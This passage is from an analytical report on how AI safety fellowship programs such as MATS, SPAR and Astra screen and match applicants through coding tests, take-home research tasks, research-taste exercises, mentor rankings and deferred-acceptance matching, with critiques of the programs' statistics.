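| Highest | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% | 30.7% |

People in the highest fifth were four times as likely to be ranked as those in the lowest. The AUC was 0.646, which is modest but clearly better than chance. Using the question as a cutoff to reject the lowest fifth would have removed 449 applicants, including about 17 of the 188 in the table whom streams later ranked.

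Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the score still had an AUC of 0.612, and the margins of error of the two figures overlap widely. These results don't really support the written summary's claim that the score predicted little more at that stage. The number of types of activity had almost no predictive value (0.525). Length of involvement was a better predictor (0.597), although MATS could extract a usable answer for only 1,235 people.

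It is less clear what the ranking question measures. A committed person will probably have thought about which risks are most serious, but so will anyone who has taken a course, and giving the expected answer requires no sacrifice. Someone who wants a job at an AI company could score 95 after reading a few articles or asking a language model, while a person who has spent years on a risk that the reference ordering ranks low could put it first and score badly. Because the score is defined as agreement with MATS, the most direct way to get a high one is to know the field's prevailing opinion, and commitment helps indirectly at best.

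Conformity could also explain why the score predicts the streams' choices. If mentors share the outlook behind the reference ordering, they may prefer applicants who share it, whether or not those applicants are better researchers or more likely to stay in the field. When MATS published the analysis in May 2026, mentors had not yet evaluated any fellows chosen that round, so MATS could not check the scores against performance.

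A program could separate these explanations by asking applicants to defend their ranking and grading the argument regardless of the order they chose. A well-argued dissent would then score higher than a memorized list. MATS itself proposes replacing the question about past activities with one about what applicants have built, published or contributed. Such work takes months, so it is harder to fake than an opinion, but asking about it also favors people who had the time to do it.

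## How do work tests, coding assessments and trial periods work?

A work test lets a program judge a sample of an applicant's work, so it doesn't have to infer ability from degrees and former employers. These tests range from a timed programming exercise to several weeks of paid research. Tests that more closely resemble real research take longer to complete and grade, so most programs give short tests to many applicants and longer ones to only a few.

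### General coding tests

CodeSignal, a company that sells timed programming tests, supplies coding assessments to MATS and LASR Labs. The applicant writes code in a browser, software runs it against test cases, and the maximum score is 600. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, MATS used a version called the Industry Coding Assessment from winter 2025 to winter 2026. This version rewards code that is easy to change, because applicants keep adding features to the same program and lose time if they have to rewrite careless early work. For example, an applicant might write a program that stores bank balances, then add transfers between accounts, then make the transfers reversible, with every earlier feature still working.

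The applicant yeedrag, who scored 600, put the average among MATS applicants at 540. Yeedrag also knew people who got in with 480 or 500, and believed that most people with a perfect score were rejected. If the average is right, the test can identify weak programmers but does little to distinguish good ones from excellent ones.

LASR Labs used a different CodeSignal test, with ten multiple-choice questions on machine learning basics, one algorithm problem and two problems on classical methods. Yeedrag guessed many of the multiple-choice answers and still scored 544. A test like this favors people who have recently taken a course in the subject. The Center for Human-Compatible AI let applicants choose one of three problems, and yeedrag had heard that one of the others was much harder than the one yeedrag picked. Giving applicants this choice makes their scores hard to compare, because they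 depend partly on spotting the easy problem.

In September 2025, an anonymous applicant to Anthropic's fellowship wrote on the employer-review site Glassdoor that the process included a CodeSignal test. According to the review, those who passed went on to three more rounds, including a 55-minute coding challenge. One anonymous review is weak evidence, but it fits Anthropic's own outline of the process.

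Coding scores had a modest association with mentors' choices in summer 2026. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* gives them an AUC of 0.606 for predicting which empirical applicants streams would rank. Adding them to the composite score raised its AUC only from 0.677 to 0.688. (Among fellows in earlier cohorts, coding scores had no clear relationship with mentor evaluations.)

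MATS also used the coding test to give rejected applicants a second chance. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 people whose composite scores were too low to advance, but whom MATS sent to the mentors anyway because their coding scores were in the top tenth. Streams ranked 5 of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally. From this comparison, MATS concludes that the second chance clearly added value.

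The comparison is unreliable. Those 14 low scorers had an average composite of 0.06, against 2.46 for all empirical applicants who reached the mentors, so some of their scores were probably missing or faulty. The rescued group averaged 2.55, so it is odd that their composite scores led to rejection at all. Streams ranked 19% of everyone at that stage, and with only 14 people, 5 successes could easily occur by chance at the same rate.

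### Coding with an AI assistant

In summer 2026, MATS replaced the standard test with a custom one called "MATS Chatbot Service". Empirical applicants for autumn 2026 took an "applied AI assessment" that lasted about 90 minutes. They wrote evaluations of a language model's outputs and could use an AI coding assistant provided with the test. For the January 2027 cohort, MATS has at least doubled the length of the coding assessment.

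Researchers now use language models for much of their coding, so a test that includes an AI assistant resembles their work. Applicants have to break the problem down, describe each part precisely and notice when the model's code is wrong. Writing an evaluation also requires deciding what counts as a good output, which is as much a research question as a programming one.

The program supplies the assistant, so all applicants use the same one and nobody gains an advantage by paying for a better one. But the assistant may be unfamiliar or poor. One applicant for autumn 2026 found the instructions confusing and the assistant frustratingly weak, but scored 435 out of 600 and got a place. That score may reflect the applicant's patience with a bad tool more than their ability to do research with a good one.

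### Take-home research tasks

In a take-home task, the applicant has a few hours to work on a research problem. For Astra, yeedrag did a five-hour research assessment on a topic the program supplied. Applicants had to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation in that time. This tests several skills that a coding assessment doesn't, including judging when to stop experimenting to leave time to explain the results.

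Astra applicants can also receive work tests from the organizations that offer places. Yeedrag got one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and one from the UK AI Security Institute. Both required written answers, and together they took about seven hours. Google DeepMind interviewed yeedrag without setting a test first, so the amount of work an applicant does depends partly on which organizations are interested in them.

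The best-documented take-home task comes from a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI ran jointly in MATS's summer 2026 cohort. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the stream reviewed about 600 empirical applicants, sent a five-hour research-engineering task to between 80 and 112 of them, and received 87 completed tests. The six applicants who then got offers from the stream averaged 31.8 on the test, and the 80 it rejected averaged 22.2.

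The 87 applicants therefore spent about 435 hours on the task, or more than 70 hours for each offer. The time may not have been wasted for the other 81, since at least one stream ranked 29% of the 80 who were rejected after the test. But nothing indicates that other streams saw the results, so each may have set its own test for the same people.

The engineers who designed the task worked independently of MATS, so the task is a useful check on the composite score. Task scores and composite scores had almost no correlation (0.05, 95% interval −0.17 to 0.26). Range restriction explains some of this, because most of the 87 had already passed the composite screen and the stream had then picked them from a larger group. The software-engineering part of the composite had the highest correlation with the task, at 0.15, but even that is compatible with zero.

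Policy applicants get writing tests instead. MATS gave one to 82 people in summer 2026, and streams ranked 16 of them. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* describes the ranked applicants' scores as visibly higher, but its table gives both groups the same mean (3.2) and median (3.5). The test could still have some predictive value that a sample of only 16 ranked applicants is too small to reveal.

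### The research-taste exercise

Research taste is hard to test because it may take months to find out whether a researcher chose a good question, but interest in testing it is growing. In announcing a residency for senior technical people in 2026, Anthropic argued that, as models improve, the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing is increasingly what matters most in AI research.

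MATS uses fictional scenarios in its tests so that specialist knowledge doesn't decide the result. Inventing the setting also lets MATS include irrelevant details to see whether applicants give them too much weight. In summer 2026, applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots in two graded parts. The autumn test took about an hour and a half and used a fictional situation involving AI. Applicants proposed hypotheses and prioritized follow-up experiments.

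MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports results for 393 people who took the summer exercise. The last two columns below show how many were invited by at least one stream to an interview or a further work test, and how many were ranked by at least one stream.

| Grade | Takers | Average score | Invited | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 76% | 47% |
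| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 62% | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 55% | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 42% | 12% |
| Flagged for misuse of AI | 24 | 64.2 | 42% | 12% |

Across the four ordinary grades, streams ranked more people at each higher one. The exercise's final score predicted who would be ranked with an AUC of 0.634 (margin of error 0.570 to 0.694), compared with 0.624 for the composite score on the same people. The margins are wide, so the two did about equally well. Ranked and unranked applicants' scores also overlapped a lot. A quarter of the applicants whom no stream ranked scored above 55, while the median ranked applicant scored 54.

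The exercise and the composite score predicted equally well but were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.03), so the two together should predict better than either alone. Combining them raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669. The 95% interval for the gain runs from just below zero to 0.095, so the gain is probably real but could be negligible.

Some of the agreement between the exercise and the rankings may be circular, because a mentor who relies on a score will rank people who did well on it, whether or not it measures anything useful. Streams had opted in to the exercise and apparently had the results, since MATS commented that they "looked past the score" when they saw evidence of AI misuse.

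The takers were also not a random group. Another 398 empirical applicants reached the mentors without taking the exercise. They had lower average composite scores (2.25 against 2.68), and streams ranked only 11% of them, compared with 26% of the takers. MATS concludes that this inflated the exercise's AUC, but this is doubtful because the AUC compares takers only with other takers. The composite score's AUC was lower among takers (0.624) than among all 791 people (0.678). Range restriction seems to have weakened the composite, so the near tie may make the exercise look better than it is.

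MATS recommended cutting the exercise from two parts to one. The parts had a correlation of 0.64, and the first part alone predicted rankings as well as the total did. A shorter exercise would be less reliable, though. If both parts measure the same quality, their correlation r estimates the reliability of one part, and the reliability of the two together is 2r/(1 + r), or 0.78. A score's correlation with other measures is proportional to the square root of its reliability, so dropping one part would weaken the exercise's correlation with later performance by about a tenth. It would also save applicants roughly half the time. Shortening the exercise seems worthwhile when it is one input among several.

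No program other than MATS seems to have published how its work-test scores relate to its choices.

### Neel Nanda's trial phase

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, runs a MATS stream with its own admissions process based almost entirely on work samples. In August 2025, Nanda invited applications for the winter 2026 cohort and asked each applicant to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. Applicants then submitted a write-up and a summary of what they had learned.

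Applicants could take up to two more hours for the summary, and general study beforehand didn't count toward the time limit. Nanda supplied a long list of suggested problems for applicants who didn't have their own. Applicants could also submit work they had already done, but Nanda held it to a higher standard.

The process then went as follows:

1. Nanda admitted the best 32 or so applicants to a paid, online phase of five weeks.
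2. For the first three weeks, they prepared part-time by reading, attending talks and doing projects of a few days with one another.
3. For the last two weeks, they worked full-time in pairs on a research sprint.
4. Nanda chose about eight people, largely on the strength of the sprint, for the 12-week research phase in Berkeley. They again worked in pairs, each pair aiming to write a paper, with an hour and a half of supervision a week.

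In Nanda's ideal application, the applicant teaches the reader something new. They state a hypothesis about how a model works, gather evidence for and against it, and explain the analysis clearly. Nanda lists clear writing, taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, skepticism and pragmatism as the qualities that count. Taste covers both choosing an interesting problem and making decisions while working on it, so the applicant's choice of problem is part of the test.

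The application is so long mainly to find the most promising people, including those without strong credentials. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had little earlier experience of interpretability, while others had already written several papers in the field. Nanda also considers the task a fairly realistic simulation of research, so applicants can learn from it whether they like the work. Some unsuccessful applicants reportedly enjoyed it enough to decide on a research career.

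Nanda acknowledges several drawbacks. The application takes a long time, and its results are still very noisy. The trial phase is competitive, which some people find very stressful, and it has so little structure that some participants do badly. Most events take place between 5 and 8 p.m. British time, which works poorly for people in Asian time zones. People with full-time jobs may also struggle to take part.

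About three quarters of those in the trial don't reach the research phase, but the median participant rated the trial as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In the summer 2025 round, five of those who weren't chosen found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability mentor, interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take, according to MATS's profile *Arthur Conmy*.

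A two-week sprint shows things that a 12-hour task can't, such as how someone responds when their first idea fails. Working in pairs also shows how well people collaborate, but it makes individual credit harder to assign. Participants may look stronger or weaker than they are because of their partner. Trying several partners during the preparation weeks should reduce this problem but not remove it.

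The trial is also large compared with the program it selects for. The trial takes 160 person-weeks (32 people for five weeks), 96 of them part-time, while the program takes 96 (eight people for 12 weeks). A program could justify that much testing only if the trial were valuable training in itself, and Nanda designed it to be.

The format has stayed the same since. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced a round with applications due on December 23, 2025, a five-week online phase for about 32 people in February and March, and a research phase for about eight starting June 1. There appears to be no public call for a later round.

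MATS identified 23 people from a trial phase among its summer 2026 applicants. Streams ranked 13 of them (57%), three times the rate for all empirical applicants who reached the mentors. Fourteen of the 23 had failed on the composite score, but streams ranked 8 of those 14, about the same share as among the 9 who had passed. A trial may reveal ability that a scored application misses. But some of the rankings may have come from the stream that ran the trial, and those would only repeat that stream's own judgment.

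### What a test measures when applicants can use AI

Programs have tried forbidding AI, supplying it, and encouraging applicants to use their own tools. The MATS coding test that yeedrag took in 2025 prohibited AI, but the test was unsupervised, so a high score could come from a good programmer or from someone willing to break the rule. The rule puts honest applicants at a disadvantage, which grows as models get better at coding.

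Nanda, by contrast, strongly recommends using language models for the application task because researchers use them in their work. The 2025 instructions suggested particular coding tools and provided a file of papers, code and tutorials, about 600,000 tokens (word fragments) long, for applicants to give to a model. Applicants remain responsible for the quality of their code and prose, and Nanda rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output.

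This policy measures what a person and a model can achieve together, which is closer to what a mentor will get from a fellow. It also avoids a ban that dishonest applicants could ignore. But it tests the person less well once a model can choose a reasonable experiment, run it and write it up, because applicants who contribute little may then produce work much like that of applicants who contribute a lot. Open-ended tasks have this problem less than coding exercises do, because someone still has to decide which question is interesting and whether to believe the result.

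MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took its summer 2026 taste exercise for misusing AI. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the top grade's 64.4, and these figures suggest that graders couldn't have told the flagged answers from the best honest ones by quality alone. The streams ranked only three of the 24, but they could mark down only the people MATS had caught. Anyone who misused AI without being caught would probably be in the top grade and be counted in its 47% success rate.

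Honest applicants can also be flagged by mistake. If a detection method wrongly flagged 2% of them, that would be seven or eight people in a group of this size, equal to nearly a third of the 24. MATS advised making the policy on AI more explicit for later rounds. A clear rule would prevent honest misunderstandings, but it wouldn't help graders tell who had followed it. For a test of unaided judgment, a live conversation about the applicant's answers would be a better check.

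### Hours, payment and timing

The table compares how long tests take in several programs. The hours for Astra, LASR Labs, ERA and the winter 2026 round of MATS come from one applicant, yeedrag, so other applicants' times could differ a good deal.

| Program and round | Test | Applicant's time | Payment for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2026 | Coding test; one mentor's work test | 2 hours; 3 hours | None mentioned |
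| MATS, January 2027 | Coding assessment | 3–5 hours | None mentioned |
| Astra, applications in late 2025 | Coding test; research assessment; two work tests | 2 hours; 5 hours; 7 hours | None mentioned |
| LASR Labs, applications in late 2025 | Machine-learning test | 2 hours | None mentioned |
| ERA, winter 2026 | Recorded interview; live interview | 0.5 hours; 1 hour | None mentioned |
| Nanda's stream, winter 2026 | Research problem | 12–20 hours, plus up to 2 for the summary | None mentioned |
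| Nanda's stream, winter 2026 | Trial phase | 5 weeks | Stipend |
| GovAI, summer 2026 | Work test | No figure | Paid |
| MATS Residency, winter 2027 | Work test, for some shortlisted applicants | No figure | Paid |

Written answers can take applicants longer than formal tests. One successful applicant for MATS's autumn 2026 cohort spent about 4 hours on tests, 20 to 25 on written answers for nine streams and 10 preparing for a 25-minute interview. The written answers included research proposals, which are also work samples, although no program seems to pay for them.

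The MATS Residency, which supports experienced researchers for 6 to 24 months, first asks applicants for one existing piece of work, such as a paper, a code repository or a policy analysis. Only shortlisted applicants then do an interview or a paid work test, depending on their track and field. Submitting existing work takes applicants little effort, but this approach suits a program for people with a substantial record much better than one for newcomers.

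Employers in the field also tend to give their longest tests late in the hiring process. According to *Our Hiring Process*, Epoch AI assigns a paid task of 5 to 10 hours after all the interviews and grades it anonymously. METR, which evaluates AI models, lists an in-person work trial as the last of its possible steps, after coding screens, take-home tests and interviews.

Cost is the main argument for testing late. Suppose a program pays $40 an hour for a five-hour test, or $200 a person. Testing all 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 would cost about $441,000, testing the 804 who reached the mentors would cost about $161,000, and testing 87 people would cost $17,400. If the program doesn't pay, applicants spend the same hours working for free. Paying them gives the program a reason to consider whether each extra test is worth setting. It also makes long tests easier to take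 for people who can't afford unpaid days.

The argument for testing early is that later tests can't help applicants whom the first screen rejected. MATS's composite screen passed about 40% of the people it scored. If research taste is as unrelated to the composite in the whole pool as it was among the 393 test takers, the screen also rejected about 60% of the applicants with the best taste. Nanda's process avoids this by putting the work sample first, but it requires many unpaid hours from applicants. If 200 people applied and spent 12 hours each, that would total 2,400 hours, or 300 for each of the eight final places.

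A time cap limits how much applicants can gain by working longer than others, but only if it can be enforced. Testing software can end a test after 90 minutes, while a cap on a take-home task depends on applicants' honesty. Because Nanda's cap exempts general study, someone with a free month can also arrive much better prepared than someone with a job. Nanda also tries to justify the effort applicants put in by making the task worth doing for its own sake, so that those he rejects have still learned something and have a piece of research to show. This justification suits an open research problem but hardly applies to a standard coding test.

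Short tests are a compromise, because a program can feasibly give them to many people before mentors get involved. MATS has moved toward this approach. In summer 2026, the taste exercise was optional for streams and came after the composite screen had narrowed the pool. For the January 2027 cohort, MATS tests empirical applicants before they choose streams. If everyone at that stage takes the same tests, MATS could compare scores across a much less selected group than the 393.

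## How do mentors choose their fellows?

Several programs use tests and central scores to narrow the pool of applicants, then let mentors choose their fellows from those who remain. Mentors often know better than the program's staff what their projects need. They also have to spend hours a week with a fellow, and will probably do so more willingly with someone they picked. MATS staff also prefer to rely on mentors' expertise because they are not themselves experts in every branch of AI safety research.

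### Mentors first or cohort first

SPAR gives mentors the most freedom. It tells prospective mentors that they make all the decisions, from the questions on the application form to the number of people they accept, and that they may accept nobody. This can go wrong when mentors and staff misunderstand each other. In fall 2025, the applicant yeedrag was rejected by every project, then heard from two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag and were surprised by the result. The mentors had apparently misunderstood how selection worked, and yeedrag got a place after contacting the organization that runs SPAR.

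Other programs, most clearly ERA, admit a cohort first and find mentors for it afterward. After ERA's staff accept a fellow, a research manager discusses the fellow's background and goals and then picks a mentor. Fellows may suggest mentors, but ERA doesn't promise them a particular one.

| Program | Who selects the fellow | How the fellow gets a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | The mentor | Applies to the mentor's project |
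| MATS | Central screening, then mentors | Mentors and applicants rank each other |
| Anthropic | Central assessments and interviews | Project selection and mentor matching |
| LASR Labs | Skills assessment and interview | States project preferences after the first week; LASR forms teams |
| GovAI | Written application, work test and interview | GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor |
| ERA | Staff | Research manager chooses after acceptance |

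Yeedrag dislikes LASR Labs' approach because applicants commit before they know whether any project will interest them. This is a risk for someone with a settled research agenda. LASR argues that choosing a question is a research decision, often the most important one, and uses the first week to teach fellows how to compare projects. A fellow who has spent a week examining the projects may also choose better than an applicant who has read a paragraph about each.

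Cohort-first selection suits programs in which fellows bring their own topics. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal with their supervisor's input, so applicants don't have to fit an existing project. Anthropic and LASR Labs offer projects designed by their researchers, but most of this work is empirical machine learning, so a person who can do one project can probably do several of the others.

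### The chain of trust

MATS uses what it calls a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. Staff oversee each step. Because mentors choose the fellows, the advisers' choice of mentors shapes the whole cohort. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80.

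MATS chose its mentors with the help of 12 advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations. It had listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30 of them. The advisers mainly rated would-be mentors in their own fields, and suggested how many fellows each should have. The median would-be mentor had four raters. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research.

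That second group matters because advisers can share a bias, and MATS suspected that its 12 advisers did. Interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of accepted mentors than of those who applied to mentor, while researchers working on evaluations and oversight made up a larger share. The advisers' ratings therefore affected which kinds of prospective fellows would find a mentor.

Outsiders can't easily check the advisers' judgment. When MATS published the procedure, a critic objected that readers could learn too little from summary statistics about the advisers' employers and interests, and asked for names. MATS replied that anonymity encouraged honest ratings, though it later named some advisers.

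Would-be mentors described their research, their mentoring experience and the projects they might supervise, none of which shows whether they are good at choosing fellows. For returning mentors, MATS also considered ratings from past fellows and research managers, but these are only indirect evidence of that skill.

### What mentors read

A mentor typically sees a résumé, the general application and answers to the stream's questions, sometimes with links to code or papers. One researcher who has reviewed applications for MATS and for internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI advises applicants to assume that readers will spend only a few minutes on a first look. Readers skim more when the answers are longer.

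Mentors read applications quickly because there are so many. MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports how many streams each group of applicants chose in summer 2026. Its averages imply that 1,059 people sent about 8,900 applications to individual streams. At five minutes each, reading them all once would take about 740 hours.

The same reviewer tends to assume that applicants oversell their projects on résumés, and trusts code more. A repository with a clear introduction and the main graph at the top shows that the applicant ran the experiments. One impressive project counts for more than seven minor ones, because the reviewer will look closely at only one or two. The reviewer rarely asks to see unpublished work listed as available "on request" unless an offer is already likely. Other mentors may have different habits.

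The most common type of stream question is about a research direction that interests the applicant. The autumn 2026 applicant mentioned earlier answered 14 questions for nine streams, writing about 4,500 words. For the stream that eventually led to an offer, the applicant explained which models to use, which evaluations to run and how early results would change the plan. This detail lets a mentor judge both whether the idea is good and whether the applicant could carry it out. A proposal that repeats the "future work" section of a published paper gives a mentor much less to judge.

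This applicant had no machine learning on their résumé and believed their written answer was the main reason they got an interview. Eight of the nine streams rejected them, and the ninth was one of their top choices.

*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a 2024 application in which the applicant wrote answers for 13 mentors and got interviews with only three of them. The applicant had twelve interviews in total, so most came from mentors for whom they had not written those answers. The mentors were most interested in two earlier projects, one on removing dangerous knowledge from models and one on testing how well models act on their own. They asked little about the applicant's software engineering.

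Written answers may therefore matter most for people whose past work doesn't already show that they fit. But both applicants succeeded, and people who wrote excellent proposals and were rejected are less likely to publish an account.

### Interviews

Most of the interviews in 2024 lasted 15 to 30 minutes, although one took 75. Some mentors wanted to brainstorm research ideas, while others asked nothing and just offered to answer questions. The author had nine interviews in one week and later regretted studying each mentor's papers so closely, because some mentors had moved on to other subjects.

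The autumn 2026 applicant had only one interview. The mentor's team had sent a paper the day before, and the applicant presented it and then discussed their own research interests. Presenting a paper at a day's notice tests how quickly someone can understand unfamiliar work, and applicants who present the same paper are easier to compare. The interview also covered one of the written answers, which the applicant had not reread.

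Yeedrag applied to Astra and had a half-hour interview with Google DeepMind, which began with a programming problem. Yeedrag had about seven minutes to work on it and didn't finish, but explained a solution aloud. The interviewer then asked about a research proposal in the application, which yeedrag had half forgotten. Yeedrag thought the interview had gone badly but still got an offer.

Mentors' conversations with applicants differ so much that doing well in one is only weak evidence of how the same person would do in another. But mentors can ask follow-up questions, which helps them tell whether applicants understand what they have written.

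### Turning rankings into offers

In 2024, each mentor sent MATS a ranked list of the people they wanted. MATS invited those at the top, then made further offers as people declined. One applicant could therefore hold several offers at once. An applicant with five offers eventually took none of them, so all five mentors had to find someone else.

The current process ends with a match based on both sides' rankings, but MATS doesn't name the method. The standard method for this kind of problem is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose two mentors, X and Y, have one place each, and three applicants have applied to both:

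| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | – |
| Ben | X | Y | – |
| Chen | Y | X | – |
| Mentor X | Ben | Ana | Chen |
| Mentor Y | Ana | Chen | Ben |

1. Each applicant proposes to their first choice. X hears from Ana and Ben, keeps Ben provisionally and rejects Ana. Y hears only from Chen and keeps Chen provisionally.
2. Ana proposes to Y. Y prefers Ana, so Y keeps Ana and releases Chen.
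3. Chen proposes to X, who prefers Ben and rejects Chen. Chen has no one left to ask, so the process stops.

Mentor X gets Ben and mentor Y gets Ana. Ana would prefer X, but X prefers Ben. Chen would accept either mentor, but both prefer the applicant they got. The match is therefore stable, meaning that no mentor and applicant would both prefer each other to their assigned outcomes.

The delay in step 1 is essential because if Y had given Chen a firm offer immediately, Ana would have ended up with nothing despite being Y's first choice. Ana could have avoided this by pretending to prefer Y. When applicants propose under deferred acceptance, none of them can get a better place by misstating their preferences.

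It can matter which side proposes. Suppose two applicants, Ana and Ben, prefer mentors X and Y respectively, while X prefers Ben and Y prefers Ana. The applicants get their first choices if they propose, and the mentors get theirs if the mentors propose. MATS applicants don't know which version, if either, applies to them.

A match also works less well when people have commitments outside it. The National Resident Matching Program, which places new American doctors in hospital training, withdrew 229 people who had certified their rankings, because they were ineligible or had taken part in an earlier match (NRMP, 2021). MATS also lost people in summer 2026, when 108 of the 126 people with offers accepted them.

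MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* compares those 108 people's placements with their preferences. Forty (37%) joined their first-choice stream and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. Since applicants chose about eight streams on average, random placement would have given far fewer people their first choice. But applicants may put a stream first because its mentor has shown interest in them, so the figures don't prove that people got the mentor they originally wanted.

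Another 18 of the 108 joined a stream without submitting a list of preferences. Deferred acceptance can't place someone without one, so MATS must have filled some places another way.

### What different streams look for

As described earlier, families of streams favor different skills, which is part of the case for letting mentors choose. MATS measured these differences in the summer 2026 data with logistic regression, estimating how each attribute changed an applicant's odds of being ranked by a family of empirical streams, with the other attributes held constant. The first five rows below show the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between applicants. A value of +0.7 means the odds double, 0 means they stay the same, and −0.7 means they halve.

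| | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability tests | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applicants | 604 | 699 | 627 |
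| Share ranked | 6.8% | 8.6% | 9.4% |

Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics had three times the odds of being chosen by interpretability streams, but mathematics made little difference in other streams. (MATS's written summary says that control streams weighted mathematics strongly negatively, but the table gives +0.15.) Mathematics makes up only 7% of the composite score, so the central screen may have rejected some applicants whom interpretability mentors would have wanted.

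The smaller differences are less certain. Each regression used only about 330 people with complete scores, and the mentors in each family of streams ranked at most 60 people, so a coefficient of 0.2 could easily be noise. The negative value for soft skills is also hard to explain, because mentors who test models for dangerous capabilities are unlikely to dislike good communicators. The score may be measuring something else.

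MATS partly adjusted the composite for fit by multiplying an applicant's research-skills score by 1.0 if their experience matched their chosen streams directly, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.6 if it was distant. This rewards people who have already worked in the area, but it doesn't change the weight given to mathematics for an interpretability applicant.

MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports the correlation between each stream's ranking of people and their composite scores, for 25 streams. The correlations range from −0.60 to +0.88, and seven are negative. MATS infers that streams differ substantially in how closely they follow the composite.

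The numbers don't support that inference, because each stream had ranked only 5 to 24 people. For a group of n people, chance gives a rank correlation a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for a group of five. Across 25 groups of these sizes, chance would produce a spread of about 0.41, and the actual spread is about 0.42. The data are therefore consistent with every stream having the same weak correlation with the composite, about 0.15. Streams may still differ, as the comparison of families suggests, but the lists are too short to show which mentors disagree with the central score.

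### Does applying to more streams help?

MATS seems to have changed its advice about how many streams to apply to. For winter 2026, it told applicants they "can and should" apply to every stream that interested them. By autumn 2026, according to the applicant who chose nine, the official advice was that extra applications did little to improve results. That matches MATS's conclusion in May from the summer data below. The last column shows the estimated chance of success per application, calculated from the average number of streams in each group with the same formula used earlier for SPAR.

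| Streams applied to | Applicants | Average composite score | Ranked by at least one | Implied chance per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 219 | 1.29 | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 3–5 | 246 | 1.37 | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| 6–10 | 292 | 2.07 | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| 11–15 | 142 | 2.32 | 26.8% | 2.5% |
| 16–20 | 78 | 2.67 | 29.5% | 1.9% |
| More than 20 | 82 | 2.51 | 23.2% | 1.0% |

MATS attributes most of the pattern to stronger applicants applying more widely. That explains part of it, since composite scores do rise with the number of streams. But people who chose three to five streams were more than three times as likely to be ranked as those who chose one or two, even though the two groups had almost the same average score. When MATS put both factors into one model, the number of streams had a larger coefficient (0.28) than the composite (0.19), although MATS writes that the composite had most of the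 influence.

The model may also be unreliable. It includes 1,059 people, but according to MATS's own funnel, only 804 reached the mentors. If the other 255 never had a chance of being ranked and mostly chose one or two streams, the 5.5% is misleadingly low. The model also seems to include policy applicants, for whom a composite designed for empirical work means little. People who apply to only one or two streams may be less interested in the program or find that few projects suit them.

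Three to five well-chosen streams seem a sensible minimum for an applicant. MATS estimated that strong answers for a stream take 45 to 90 minutes, but the autumn 2026 applicant needed closer to two hours. Applicants had only about a week for those answers and the tests, so a tenth application would probably have weakened the other nine. That applicant wished they had chosen three to five streams, and recommends streams with several mentors because several people then read the same application.

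A strong applicant's form takes mentors as long to read as a weak one's, but MATS saw little need to limit how many streams a person could choose, reasoning that weak applicants rarely apply to many. The 302 people who chose more than ten streams sent about 60% of all stream applications. A limit of ten would have reduced the total by roughly a quarter, but it might have disadvantaged people with broad interests.

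### Whom mentor choice favors

Mentors can choose people whom a shared formula would overlook. In late 2025, one MATS mentor described picking fellows who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking, without feeling much pressure to produce a paper. A central process that rewarded publications and coding would probably have rejected some of them. But unusual applicants need to find such a mentor. Another person in the same discussion was new to AI, had no coding skills, and had wanted to think and write about intelligence, but found almost nobody offering that. Most mentors seemed to want help testing a specific hypothesis.

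It is less clear that mentors need to choose their fellows to be committed to them. SPAR says many of its mentors later invite fellows back for other projects or hire them. But LASR Labs also reports that many alumni have continued working with their supervisors, even though it forms its teams after admission.

When each mentor decides, there is also no common standard. One mentor can like an application that eight others reject, and the applicant can't tell whether the difference comes from the project's needs, the mentor's taste or luck. A mentor with a few minutes per application will also find it easiest to recognize ability in work like their own, which favors people from neighboring research groups even if the mentor doesn't know them. If each mentor picks people with training and interests similar to their own, a program needs varied mentors to get varied fellows.

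Well-known mentors attract the most applications and so have the least time for each. SPAR's most popular project received 249 applications, which would take about 21 hours to read at five minutes each, and SPAR asks mentors to commit only 2 to 10 hours a week. A mentor with that many applicants has to rely on quick signals such as a familiar employer or university, while a mentor with five applicants can talk with each of them at length. ERA avoids overloading popular mentors by assigning mentors itself, but its fellows don't make the final decision about whom they work with.

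## How do language models write and screen applications?

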